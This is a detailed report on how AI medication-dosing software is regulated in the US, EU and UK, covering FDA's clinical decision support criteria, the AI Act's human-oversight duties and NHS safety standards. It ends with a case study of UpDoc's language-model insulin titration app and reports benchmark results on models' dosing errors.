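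A calculator that multiplies 15 mg/kg by a weight of 80 kg to get 1,200 mg seems to fit this description, since anyone can check the result by hand. But none of the policy's seven examples is a drug dose. Elsewhere, FDA says it regulates software that uses patient data to "calculate dosage or create a dosage plan for radiation therapy". This wording includes drug doses if "for radiation therapy" applies only to the plan, but not if it also applies to "calculate dosage".

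FDA's *Step 7*, part of an online questionnaire for developers, does not resolve this. An earlier question is whether the software performs simple calculations, and a developer who answers yes learns that FDA will probably not enforce its rules. A later question is whether the software analyses an individual patient's data and gives a specific output, and answering yes suggests that FDA regulates the software. The weight calculator arguably does both, but its developer could stop at the earlier question. Software that combines a population model with a measured drug level is less ambiguous, because few people would call that a simple calculation.

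The manufacturer rules also don't apply to a licensed practitioner who writes a program solely for their own practice, because the policy doesn't count them as a manufacturer, even if colleagues in the same group practice use the program. The policy names physicians, dentists and optometrists, so it is less clear whether this exclusion covers a pharmacist whose dosing spreadsheet spreads through a hospital group.

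### What the clinician must be able to see

For independent review, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling contain four kinds of information. The examples again use the invented drug.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended user and patients | For hospital pharmacists treating adults, when the decision is not urgent |
| Inputs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | Current weight, today's creatinine, and a drug level with its exact sampling time |
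| How developers built and tested the method | The patients behind the model, its average error, and groups in which it is untested |
| What is known and unknown about this patient | Creatinine is three days old; the level was 29.8 mg/L, but the model predicted 20.8 |

Information about the individual patient is the most useful for monitoring. FDA mentions missing, corrupted and unexpected input values. In its example of software that lists treatments for kidney failure, the output shows whether the record lacked any expected information. Tucuxi-CDSS already warns when it fills in a missing value.

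Software can fail this criterion even when it offers several options and the decision is not urgent. In one of FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but it is still a device because clinicians cannot tell which information from the record it uses, which factors influenced its advice, or whether the test cases were independent of the training cases. The same gaps would make it hard to review a dose recommended by a learned policy, however much data its developers had used.

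Under the 2026 guidance, developers should also avoid information overload by putting the most relevant facts first and making further detail available. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to allow more general descriptions, which helps companies that want to protect their algorithms. A short explanation is easier to read on a ward, but it could omit that few patients in the validation study had severe obesity, which a pharmacist needs to know when such a patient arrives.

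### Review on paper and in practice

Software can meet the independent review criterion without anyone reviewing its advice, because the criterion depends on what the software is intended to enable. A developer can provide a full explanation that clinicians never open. Doctors in the simulated sepsis ward looked longer at unsafe doses but not noticeably longer at the explanations. In the European warfarin project, choosing a dose with software took 94 seconds on average, which is enough time to compare the dose with the previous one but not to assess a validation study.

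FDA recognises part of the problem. Its guidance says that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, and that developers may sometimes need usability testing to check whether clinicians can review the advice. When FDA was asked at the town hall what evidence would be suitable, it said it had no specific recommendations, although it may request test results if it doubts that a product qualifies.

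A manufacturer cannot force a pharmacist to read an explanation, and requiring large trials would defeat much of the purpose of an exemption. But a small test with planted errors, like the one for Tucuxi-CDSS, would be useful if pharmacists took it under normal time pressure. They might miss many of the errors, since the expert in the Tucuxi-CDSS test missed more than half of the faulty cases.

Language models make it harder to know what the clinician is reviewing. FDA said at the same event that software with a language model can meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. A system that passes values to a calculator can show the values, the formula and the result for a pharmacist to check. A chatbot that produces the dose itself can explain it convincingly, but the explanation may not describe how it arrived at the number. A clinician reviewing one answer also can't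 tell how much the next would differ, and the chatbots that Hambrick and colleagues tested sometimes gave very different doses for the same case.

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to devices that use generative AI. It discussed testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. Monitoring matters because a company can change the language model in a product that hospitals already use.

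### What hospitals and professional bodies require

A hospital remains responsible for safe treatment whether or not its software is a medical device. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, set anticoagulant requirements that took effect in 2019. Hospitals had to use approved protocols for starting and continuing treatment, and have a written policy on laboratory tests before and during it. Staff had to use a current INR to adjust warfarin doses, so software that calculated a dose from an old result would not have met the requirement. The commission reorganised its safety goals in January 2026, so hospitals should check the current wording.

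The Joint Commission's guidance on AI is voluntary. It published this in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations. The guidance has seven elements:

- policies and governance
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- continuing quality monitoring
- confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
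- staff training

It covers AI of every kind, so a hospital still has to decide what to monitor for a dosing agent. For vancomycin software, that could include the share of patients within the target range, the number of kidney injuries and how often pharmacists change the recommended dose. Confidential reporting is especially useful for exempt software, because device law does not require its makers to report injuries to FDA.

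The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists said in a 2020 statement that pharmacists should help design, validate, introduce and evaluate AI that affects the use of medicines. Pharmacists are well placed to notice when a model does not suit the hospital's patients, or when a new laboratory method changes the measured drug levels entered into the software.

Under the American Medical Association's 2023 principles, a qualified person should intervene at specified points in decisions influenced by AI, and physicians should apply their own judgement earlier as the potential for harm rises. For a drug with a narrow therapeutic index, a hospital could follow this by having the clinician choose a dose first, as in the simulated sepsis ward. That takes time, so it is easier to justify for a first dose or a large change than for routine adjustments. State rules can reduce physician involvement,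 as Utah's waiver for AI prescription renewals does, but they do not change whether federal law treats the software as a device.

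## European Union and United Kingdom: duties of makers and hospitals

In the European Union, software intended to guide an individual patient's treatment is a medical device even if a clinician can check every step, so dosing software normally needs a CE mark. EU law has no exemption like the one based on FDA's four criteria. How closely anyone examines the software before it gets the mark depends on the harm a wrong output could cause. From August 2028 the AI Act will add duties for makers and hospitals, unless a pending reform of device law changes this.

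### How possible harm sets the class

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with the strictest rules for class III. Rule 11 covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

| What such a decision could cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible harm to health | III |
| Serious harm to health, or surgery | IIb |
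| Less serious harm | IIa |

Makers of devices in class IIa or higher need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. Monitoring flags attached to a dose fall under the same part of the rule. A separate part covers software intended only for monitoring, as Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* explains.

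Read literally, Rule 11 would put most dosing software in class III, because a wrong dose of warfarin or insulin can kill and the rule does not mention how likely that is. Regulators from all member states interpret the rule less strictly in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025), which is not legally binding. They consider both how ill the patient is and how directly the software's output determines treatment. The output can count as less direct when a clinician reviews it before acting than when the software itself treats the patient.

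These classifications apply that approach to three examples and are not official decisions.

| Software | Reasoning | Likely class | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin calculator | Serious condition, but a clinician reviews the dose and the next INR can reveal an error | IIa | IIb or III |
| Vancomycin tool | The infection may be life-threatening, and a pharmacist reviews the dose | IIb | III |
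| Self-adjusting insulin pump | It reads glucose and changes the dose itself | III | III |

The pump falls under Rule 22, which puts treatment devices in class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they treat the patient, as in closed-loop systems. The pump's control program does not get a separate class under Rule 11, which the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, reads as covering only stand-alone software. Greenlight Guru's *Explaining MDCG 2019-11* quotes the rule that software that drives a device takes that device's class.

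### When the AI Act applies

A dosing agent is high-risk under the AI Act if it meets two conditions set out in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The AI must be a product covered by one of the listed safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product must need third-party assessment. The Medical Device Regulation is on the list, so AI dosing software in class IIa or above meets both conditions. The doubt about the warfarin calculator's class therefore affects how closely a notified body examines it, but not whether it is high-risk.

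It is harder to decide whether a given program counts as AI at all. Under the Act's definition, AI must infer its outputs, which a learned policy or a language model clearly does. A protocol that only applies rules written by clinicians may fall outside the definition, and pharmacokinetic software is in between. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds a list of AI types for the bodies that certify them, and the list includes expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation. Vancomycin software searches for the most probable clearance, so its maker would take a risk by assuming that the Act does not apply.

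The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and set new dates for the high-risk rules. For uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, the rules apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in medical devices and other products under the listed safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original date.

If a maker lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until the design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore use a 2027 dosing agent for years without the duties described below. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The omnibus does not specify whether that includes every public hospital, or whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change.

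One duty, in force since February 2025, already requires hospitals that use AI to address their staff's understanding of it. The omnibus softened this duty, so hospitals must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Article 14: what the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Makers can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the hospital to take. The safeguards must match the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts, so a pump that doses a sleeping patient needs more of them than a dose calculator. The article also lists five things the overseer must be able to do.

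To understand the system's limits and monitor it, a pharmacist using the vancomycin tool needs much the same information that the FDA recommends for independent review. The software should also show problems during use, such as a measured drug level that is far from the predicted one. Listing the limits in a manual helps little if the pharmacist has to remember them at the bedside.

The article calls for awareness of automation bias, particularly with systems that make recommendations. Awareness may not be enough, since doctors in the simulated sepsis ward shifted their doses after unsafe advice even though they mostly rejected it. The maker could build in a safeguard from that experiment by having the clinician enter a dose before seeing the system's recommendation.

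**Interpreting the output correctly.** In the earlier example, a screen that showed only "1,530 mg a day" would leave out the one-in-four chance that the AUC falls outside the target range. Adding a likely range for the AUC and the date of the next drug level would help the pharmacist interpret the dose.

**Disregard, override or reverse the output.** A clinician who rejects a calculated dose needs another way to choose one, such as a written protocol. Clinicians will override less often if rejecting a dose takes six clicks instead of the one needed to accept it. Reversal works only before the patient receives the drug. Afterwards, the patient may need treatment, such as sugar after too much insulin.

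The person overseeing the system must be able to intervene or stop it in a safe state. For an insulin pump, that state is usually the preset basal rate. A separate drip pump keeps running even if its dosing program stops. The maker therefore has to define what happens to the drug as well as to the software.

All five duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the maker only has to enable oversight. Article 14 sets no pass mark, such as a minimum share of wrong doses that pharmacists must catch. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has written a guideline on the article, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how to prove compliance. A test with planted errors, like the one suggested for exempt US software, would be convincing evidence here too.

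### Article 26: what the hospital must do

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations and professionals that use an AI system in their work. The omnibus did not change the article's text. A hospital must follow the maker's instructions and meet several more specific duties that matter for dosing.

The hospital has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is easy to overlook, and the nurse in San Francisco felt that she lacked it. A hospital with no pharmacist on duty at weekends, as was the case in Würzburg, would also need either to train a doctor to take over on those days or to stop using the software then.

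A hospital that controls the input data must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. For vancomycin, this mostly means current weights, recent creatinine results and true sampling times. The word "representative" makes more sense for the hospital's patients as a group than for one patient's blood test, for example when a hospital with many severely obese patients considers a model built on data from few such patients.

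The hospital must also monitor the system and tell the maker about problems. If it has reason to think the software presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authority. After a serious incident, it must inform the maker immediately, then the authorities. Device law already requires makers to report serious incidents, and the AI Act as adopted in 2024 narrowed its notification rules for medical devices to avoid double reports. That leaves some doubt about how much a hospital must also report to the AI authority. Telling the maker is the safe minimum, because the same fault may be affecting other hospitals.

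The hospital must keep any automatic logs it controls for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. A useful log records the inputs, the recommended dose, the dose the clinician chose and the time of each. Six months is enough to investigate a recent overdose, but a hospital that wants to compare kidney injuries before and after an update will need to keep its logs longer.

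| Task | Maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the model | Tests and documents them | Checks that its patients fall within them |
| Oversight | Builds the controls and specifies what overseers need | Chooses, trains and supports the overseers |
| Input data | Specifies which data the software needs | Supplies correct and current data |
| Monitoring | Looks for faults across all users | Watches local results and suspends use if necessary |
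| Logs | Builds in automatic recording | Keeps the logs it controls |

This division of duties works less well at home. A patient who wears an insulin pump is the main overseer but not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Nobody in the home has a duty to train the patient or arrange a substitute, so oversight depends more on the maker's design.

A hospital can also become the legal maker without intending to. If it sets up a general chatbot to recommend insulin doses, it changes the chatbot's intended purpose and may take on all the duties of a high-risk system's provider. Under the omnibus, the chatbot company must then share known limitations and failure modes and give technical access for testing. But the company is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. It can do this in its terms of use,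 which would leave the hospital with the maker's duties and little help from the company.

### Extra protection or the same work twice?

Device law already requires makers to manage risks, provide clinical evidence and monitor their products. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, wants AI requirements placed inside that law to avoid overlapping obligations. The European Parliament supported this during the omnibus negotiations and voted in March 2026 to move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, according to Medical Device Network. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep parallel requirements. MedTech Europe reports that the Council's position prevailed, and medical devices stayed in Section A, although machinery moved to Section B.

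The case for keeping the AI Act's rules is that they address risks particular to AI. The omnibus lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness and lack of transparency, and describes the Act as complementing product law without duplicating it. Few people in the industry would agree that the Act avoids duplicating paperwork. The omnibus allows for some overlap by letting the same notified body assess both sets of requirements together. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that makers can skip the matching AI Act requirement.

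That power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it can reduce the maker's duties under Article 14 but not the hospital's under Article 26. The distinction is sensible because the two laws overlap far more for makers, who can reasonably complain about documenting the same risk twice. Device law mainly regulates how companies develop and sell a product and leaves much of its use on a ward to national rules, so a hospital that has never named an overseer for its dosing software cannot make the same complaint.

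This could change under amendments to device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025. They would make device law the primary framework for AI devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Several member states support limiting the AI Act in this way, and some of them also want stronger powers to set AI requirements within device law, according to the Council of the European Union's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). In June 2026 the member states had not yet agreed on a common position, and Parliament was aiming to vote on its own position in early 2027.

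Until a new law takes effect, August 2028 remains the date for devices. If the reform moves devices to Section B, Articles 14 and 26 will no longer apply to them directly. The maker's oversight duties could fairly easily be added to device law, but the hospital's are more likely to be dropped because that law has few provisions for hospitals to build on. The proposal also revises how software is classified, and a program that dropped to class I would no longer need a notified body or count as high-risk.

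### United Kingdom: device rules under review

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI used for treatment as a medical device under regulations from 2002, which follow an older European directive that lacks Rule 11. A stand-alone dosing calculator can therefore fall in class I, where the maker declares conformity without a notified body, although the same program would be at least class IIa in the EU. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale. The MHRA is still considering what the specific rules for AI should be.

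In England, two existing NHS clinical-safety standards divide duties much as Articles 14 and 26 do. DCB0129 applies to makers of health IT and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Both require a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician, a hazard log, and a safety case that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. They cover health software whether or not it is AI or a medical device, so they apply even to a simple on-screen dosing protocol. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so hospitals should check the current versions.

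In the earlier example of a wrong sampling time, the maker's log would list the hazard that a mistimed sample leads the software to cut the dose too far. The maker might add a warning for when the level does not fit the recorded time. The hospital's log would cover what the maker cannot control, such as whether nurses scan each sample when they draw it or type in the time at the end of a shift. If the hospital never reads the maker's safety case, it may assume that the software catches an error the maker expected nurses to prevent.

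HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 responses to a call for evidence that closed in February 2026 disagreed that the present rules are sufficient. Respondents to such calls are not a random sample, and people content with the rules have less reason to respond.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA set up in 2025, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises them. The Commission recommends authorising new AI models in stages, with close supervision at first. It also recommends continuous monitoring in real use, a public way to search for safety problems with a particular device, and stronger enforcement powers for the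 MHRA.

Staged authorisation would suit dosing software. A vancomycin tool might start on two wards with a pharmacist approving every dose, then expand to others once the hospital had measured drug levels and kidney injuries in enough patients. The main difficulty is deciding how many patients are enough, since serious harm is rare and a few hundred uneventful treatments would not rule it out. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, says the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at this scale.

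Liability is also unsettled. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recognises that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for software errors they could not realistically have managed. For example, a pharmacist who approves a dose from a faulty model may have had no way to see the fault. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, welcomed this recognition but was disappointed by a lack of specific recommendations. The Commission's recommendations have no legal force, and the Commission (2026) expects a separate cross-government response. Until new rules follow, hospitals in England have the existing device law and the two NHS standards.

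## UpDoc: a language-model agent that adjusts insulin at home

UpDoc, a prescription app from a US company of the same name, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take at home. A clinician approves the rules for changing the dose, but not each change. The oversight rules for hospitals, by contrast, assume that a professional sees each recommended dose before the patient receives it. Patients can report their glucose to UpDoc by speaking or typing, and the company says that large language models handle the conversation. A separate calculation sets the dose.

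### Why the language model doesn't set the dose

Language models can be good at dose arithmetic. Harp, in the research digest JournalFeed, describes a test in which two older models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude-3.0, calculated children's doses faster and more accurately than experienced nurses. Dosing a real patient is harder because the model also has to find the relevant facts in a long record and apply the right rule to them.

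*Don’t stop the heart*, a 2026 preprint, tested this with potassium, for which even a small dosing error can cause a fatal heart rhythm. A panel of clinicians wrote dosing rules and 20 cases of low potassium. The researchers gave each case to GPT-5-chat three times with the rules and three times without. Average accuracy was 45% without the rules and 65% with them. Errors were most common on the dose and on other treatments the patient needed at the same time. The model expressed high confidence in every answer, so its confidence can't be used to flag errors.

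Some of those errors are open to dispute, because the 54 clinicians who reviewed the cases agreed with the recommended treatment only about two-thirds of the time. But the study shows the difference between giving a language model a rule and writing the rule into a program. The program always gives the same dose for the same inputs, and a tester can check what it does at each limit.

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test based on real hospital prescriptions. It has 1,547 multiple-choice questions written from the records of 584 patients at a US hospital. Each question gives the patient's history and a timeline of test results and treatments, then lists about seven options on average. Each option is a drug with its dose and route, such as by mouth or into a vein. The model has to pick everything the doctors prescribed at that moment and none of the five wrong options.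 A wrong option would suit a slightly different patient, such as one without a penicillin allergy.

| Model | Exactly the right set | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 46.1% | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 | 48.7% | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% | 58.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 45.2 |
| Random choice | 1.1% | 31.3 |

The F1 score gives partial credit by combining the share of chosen options that were right with the share of right options that the model chose. The stricter measure penalizes a forgotten drug and a dangerous extra one equally, so a score below 50% does not mean that half the answers would have harmed someone. Still, about a fifth of GPT-5's choices were wrong on average. It found the exact answer in 69.2% of questions with one correct option, but in only 6.0% of those with seven or more. Extra training on medical texts raised F1 by at most 2.2 points.

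The individual mistakes are more useful for judging a dosing agent. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, an anticoagulant closely related to heparin, for a patient whose record listed a heparin allergy. Gemini-3.1-Pro chose concentrated sugar solution for a patient whose glucose was already 151 mg/dL. In another case, GPT-5.4 had the patient's creatinine, 2.3 mg/dL, but did not infer that the kidneys were working poorly, and it chose magnesium, which the kidneys remove.

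Chen and colleagues then took 137 cases in which two smaller Gemini models had picked a drug the patient was allergic to, and repeated the allergy list at the end of the question. In 117 cases (85%), the models now avoided every drug on the list. They could evidently match drugs to allergies, but had missed a line earlier in a long text. A short program that checks each drug against the allergy list would be a more dependable safeguard than a reminder that failed in 15% of these cases.

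RxEval has limits. The models chose doses from a list and did not have to calculate them. GPT-5 models helped write the questions, which could have made the test easier or harder for the GPT-5 models being tested. A physician checked 95 of the wrong options and found almost all of them clearly inappropriate, but the sample was small. Companies have since released stronger models.

UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which OpenEvidence, a product built for medicine, gave a dangerously high drug dose and misread research. OpenEvidence had the best score in the antibiotic test by Hambrick and colleagues, so a tool with good average agreement can still give a dangerous answer.

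Doximity, a US company that sells AI tools to doctors and hospitals, released its own research in October 2026. Its dose verification tool, DoseCheck, outperformed general-purpose models, which the company described as rife with errors (Hughes, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*). This comparison is weaker evidence than the independent tests because Doximity has an obvious interest in the result. *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) describes DoseCheck's launch as part of the company's competitive positioning. The design of Doximity's own assistant is more telling. It leaves calculations to deterministic tools, programs that always give the same output for the same input, and UpDoc does the same.

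### What FDA cleared

The FDA cleared UpDoc (K253281) on 23 December 2025 for prescription use by adults with type 2 diabetes. People with type 1 diabetes should not use it.

FDA's decision summary describes a product with a part for the clinician, a part for the patient and two services that run on remote servers.

| Part | Role |
|---|---|
| Provider portal | The clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment rules, the glucose targets and the safety instructions |
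| Patient app | The patient logs glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, and receives instructions |
| Conversation Service, or "UpDoc Agent" | Talks with the patient |
| Clinical Service | Handles the clinical side, probably including the dose calculation |

The last two roles are partly inferred. FDA names both services and says that the remote software computes the insulin instructions from the clinician's settings, but does not specify which service does what. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) interprets the roles the same way, based on the public record and UpDoc's patents. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA clearance, notes that the patents do not prove how the cleared product works.

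UpDoc did not need a clinical study. The company showed that the software was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier system that also recommends the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes. It submitted usability tests with patients and clinicians, a software hazard analysis, and software test results. FDA's reviewers applied the documentation requirements for software of "major" concern because a wrong insulin recommendation could seriously harm a patient.

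### From a spoken reading to a new dose

FDA's summary mentions a target range for fasting glucose, an average of several readings and a maximum dose, but gives no values for them. An invented protocol can still show how an adjustment could work.

Suppose a clinician prescribes a long-acting insulin that the patient injects every evening. The patient now takes 22 units, and the maximum is 40. The target glucose before breakfast is 80 to 130 mg/dL. Every three days, the software averages the last three morning readings and adds 2 units to the dose if the average is above 130. If any reading is below 70, the software cuts the dose by 4 units and alerts the clinic.

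The patient's blood sugar was 148 mg/dL on Monday and 162 on Tuesday. On Wednesday she tells the app, "One fifty-five this morning, and I took my shot last night."

| Step | Who or what does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rules | Clinician, weeks earlier | Target, size of each change and maximum dose |
| Turn speech into data | Language model | Glucose 155 mg/dL, insulin taken |
| Ask about what is missing | Language model | No shakiness, sweating or other symptoms |
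| Check that a change is safe | Fixed rules | Three readings, none below 70, no missed dose |
| Calculate | Fixed rules | Average 155, so 22 + 2 = 24 units |
| Give the instruction | Language model and app | "Take 24 units tonight" |

The language model never chooses the dose of 24, but it handles the information used to calculate it and writes the sentence that tells the patient. The safest design would display the calculated dose directly on the screen, because a model could also misstate a correctly calculated dose.

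Several flags could stop the titration. A missing reading would leave too little data for the average. After a missed injection, high glucose would no longer show that the dose is too low. At 40 units, the software would have to stop and ask the clinician. A low reading or symptoms of hypoglycaemia should do more than stop the next increase, because the patient may need sugar at once and a smaller dose that evening.

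FDA's summary confirms that the clinician configures instructions for non-emergency low glucose, high glucose and related symptoms. It does not specify which glucose reading stops a dose increase, which reading alerts the clinic or how soon anyone has to respond, so a clinic needs to decide these points before its first patient starts. The patient's household also needs to know when to call for emergency help.

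### The Stanford trial

UpDoc grew out of a randomised trial at Stanford, which Nayak and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023. Nayak and his co-author Sharif Vakili founded UpDoc. The trial ran from 2021 to 2022 and enrolled 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a once-daily long-acting insulin. For eight weeks, half used a voice agent on a smart speaker, which asked about their glucose and insulin and followed a clinician's protocol to tell them when to change the dose, while the other half had usual care.

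| | Voice agent | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16 | 16 |
| Median time to the optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients with controlled glucose | 13 (81%) | 4 (25%) |
| Change in average fasting glucose | Down 46 mg/dL | Up 23 mg/dL |
| Insulin doses taken as instructed | 83% | 50% |

More than half of the patients in usual care had not reached their optimal dose when the trial ended. The difference in glucose control, 56 percentage points, is too large to attribute to chance, but its size is uncertain because the trial had so few patients. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 28 to 85 points.

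The cause of the improvement is less clear. The voice agent gave patients frequent contact and reminders as well as faster dose changes, and they took far more of their insulin. A nurse who phoned every few days and followed the same protocol might have achieved much the same. The software would still be useful in that case, since few clinics have a nurse with time for those calls. But the trial did not isolate the effect of the technology, and patients knew which group they were in.

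The trial was much too small to establish safety. A serious harm that affects one patient in 20 would have a 44% chance of not appearing among the 16 people who used the agent. Eight weeks is also too short to see what happens when a patient's kidneys get worse or the novelty of talking to a speaker wears off.

The cleared product also goes well beyond what the trial tested. FDA lists 14 supported insulin products, including fast-acting ones for meals and mixtures of fast- and slower-acting insulin. Fast-acting insulin is harder to adjust safely because the right dose depends on what the patient is about to eat. The company first publicly described its technology as based on language models in January 2024, after the trial had ended. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence for titration by voice at home, but it provides little information about how often a language model misunderstands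 a patient.

Larger studies would be needed to answer that. In June 2026 UpDoc named Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health as sites for its first deployments. Average glucose alone would not be enough to judge the results, so the sites should also report low readings, how long clinics take to answer alerts, and how often the recorded number differs from what the patient said.

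### The company's claim and FDA's summary

On 25 June 2026, UpDoc announced what it called the first FDA-cleared clinical AI platform for delivering care to patients in real time. According to Innolitics, UpDoc said in the announcement the product uses patient-facing large language models. In 2024, journalists reported that the models the company used included GPT-4 and Google's medical model MedLM.

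FDA's summary describes software that provides insulin instructions "based on a healthcare provider-specified treatment plan", and does not mention artificial intelligence or a language model. FDA classifies the software as a drug dose calculator. The parts of the summary closest to the company's description are the name UpDoc Agent and a mention of voice and text. The summary therefore does not show whether FDA's reviewers examined a language model, which one, or how often it recorded the wrong number.

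These accounts can both be true, because a company can build a calculator, put a language model in front of it and get the whole product cleared as a dose calculator. The announcement may also have referred to a newer clearance. Innolitics raised this possibility the same day, because FDA often adds clearances to its public database some time after companies announce them.

The claim to be first is hard to check because FDA's public summary does not identify UpDoc as a language-model product, and summaries of other products may omit the same detail. The clearance does not mean that FDA has approved a language model to choose insulin doses.

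### Approving a protocol instead of each dose

This arrangement puts the clinician on the loop and saves a lot of work. A clinic with 200 patients whose doses are reviewed every three days would have to make about 67 decisions a day. At 94 seconds each, the average for warfarin dosing with software in the European project, that would take an hour and three-quarters. Under the protocol, staff can spend that time on patients with low readings, missing data or doses near the maximum.

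Giving up clinician review of each dose may reduce safety less than it seems. In the iNCDSS trial, physicians who reviewed every insulin dose accepted 98.9% of the recommendations. One careful decision about a protocol could protect a patient better than dozens of quick approvals. But a mistake in the protocol affects every later dose. If the clinician types a maximum of 400 units instead of 40, nobody checks the next dose before the patient takes it. A second person should check the limits, and the portal should reject implausible values.

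#### A misheard reading

Suppose the patient's last three readings are 112, 108 and 60 mg/dL. She says "this one's sixty" when she reports the third, and the software records 160.

With the true readings, the low value triggers a 4-unit dose cut and an alert to the clinic. With the wrong reading, the average is (112 + 108 + 160) / 3 = 127, which is in range, so the dose stays the same and the clinic gets no alert. Averaging does prevent a dose increase in this case. A clinician who later looks at the chart will see an unremarkable week with one high reading.

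The simplest protection against mishearing is for the app to show the number and ask the patient to confirm it before calculating the dose. A meter that sends its readings by Bluetooth, which UpDoc supports, avoids speech. Testing alone cannot rule out mishearing, because even if the software recorded 300 spoken readings without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a patient who reports one reading a day would have about a one in four chance of at least one wrong number in a month.

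#### Readings and reports that are false

Confirming a blood sugar reading with the patient does not help when the number is false. Sugar on a finger can make a meter read too high, and some patients guess a value when they skip the test. Averaging readings reduces the effect of one bad reading, but a damaged batch of test strips could make every reading too high or every reading too low.

False reports about insulin can do more harm. Suppose the patient injects only every other day but tells the app that she takes every dose. Her glucose stays high, so the software adds 2 units every three days and reaches 40 units after 27 days, though she actually averages 20 units a day. If she then goes into hospital and a nurse gives her 40 units every evening, she will receive twice as much insulin as before.

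Patients in the trial's usual-care group took roughly half of their doses, so this is a realistic risk. The clinician might notice that glucose has not responded to nine increases in a row, but only if they looked before the month ended. A lower maximum would involve the clinic sooner. At 30 units, the software would reach its limit after 12 days, but patients who really need more insulin would also have to wait for the clinic.

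#### Facts that the protocol doesn't use

A morning reading can look normal even if glucose fell too low at three in the morning. A continuous sensor would show the drop, but a patient who relies on one finger-prick test a day may sleep through it. Kidney disease can make the same dose of insulin last longer, and steroid tablets raise glucose while the patient takes them. The protocol might correctly raise the insulin dose during a course of steroids, then leave the patient on far too much insulin when the course ends.

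In conversation, a patient may mention the steroids without being asked, which is an advantage over a form with fixed fields. But the data FDA lists for the app are glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin taken. If the calculation has no place for a new medicine, the language model has to identify the remark as important and send it to the clinic. The RxEval models missed allergies that were plainly in the record, so a clinic should not rely on this and should ask about new medicines and illness at fixed intervals. Such facts will matter more in UpDoc's work on heart-failure drugs, because the safety of those drugs also depends on blood pressure and blood tests.

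#### Updates after approval

The software can also change after the clinician approves the protocol it runs. FDA authorised a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the company may make without a new clearance if it follows agreed tests. For example, the company may change the default glucose target, the number of readings in the average, the maximum dose a clinician can set, or the symptoms the software recognises as hypoglycaemia. It may also add carbohydrate counting and new languages.

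The plan's safeguards are strict where the output is easy to check. Every automated test must pass, unit conversions must have no errors, and the dosing logic must remain deterministic. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. The company must notify users of changes, but a notice is easy to miss, and a new definition of hypoglycaemia symptoms could change which patients the clinic hears about. The clinician should have to confirm the protocol again after any update that affects a target, a dose limit or an alert.

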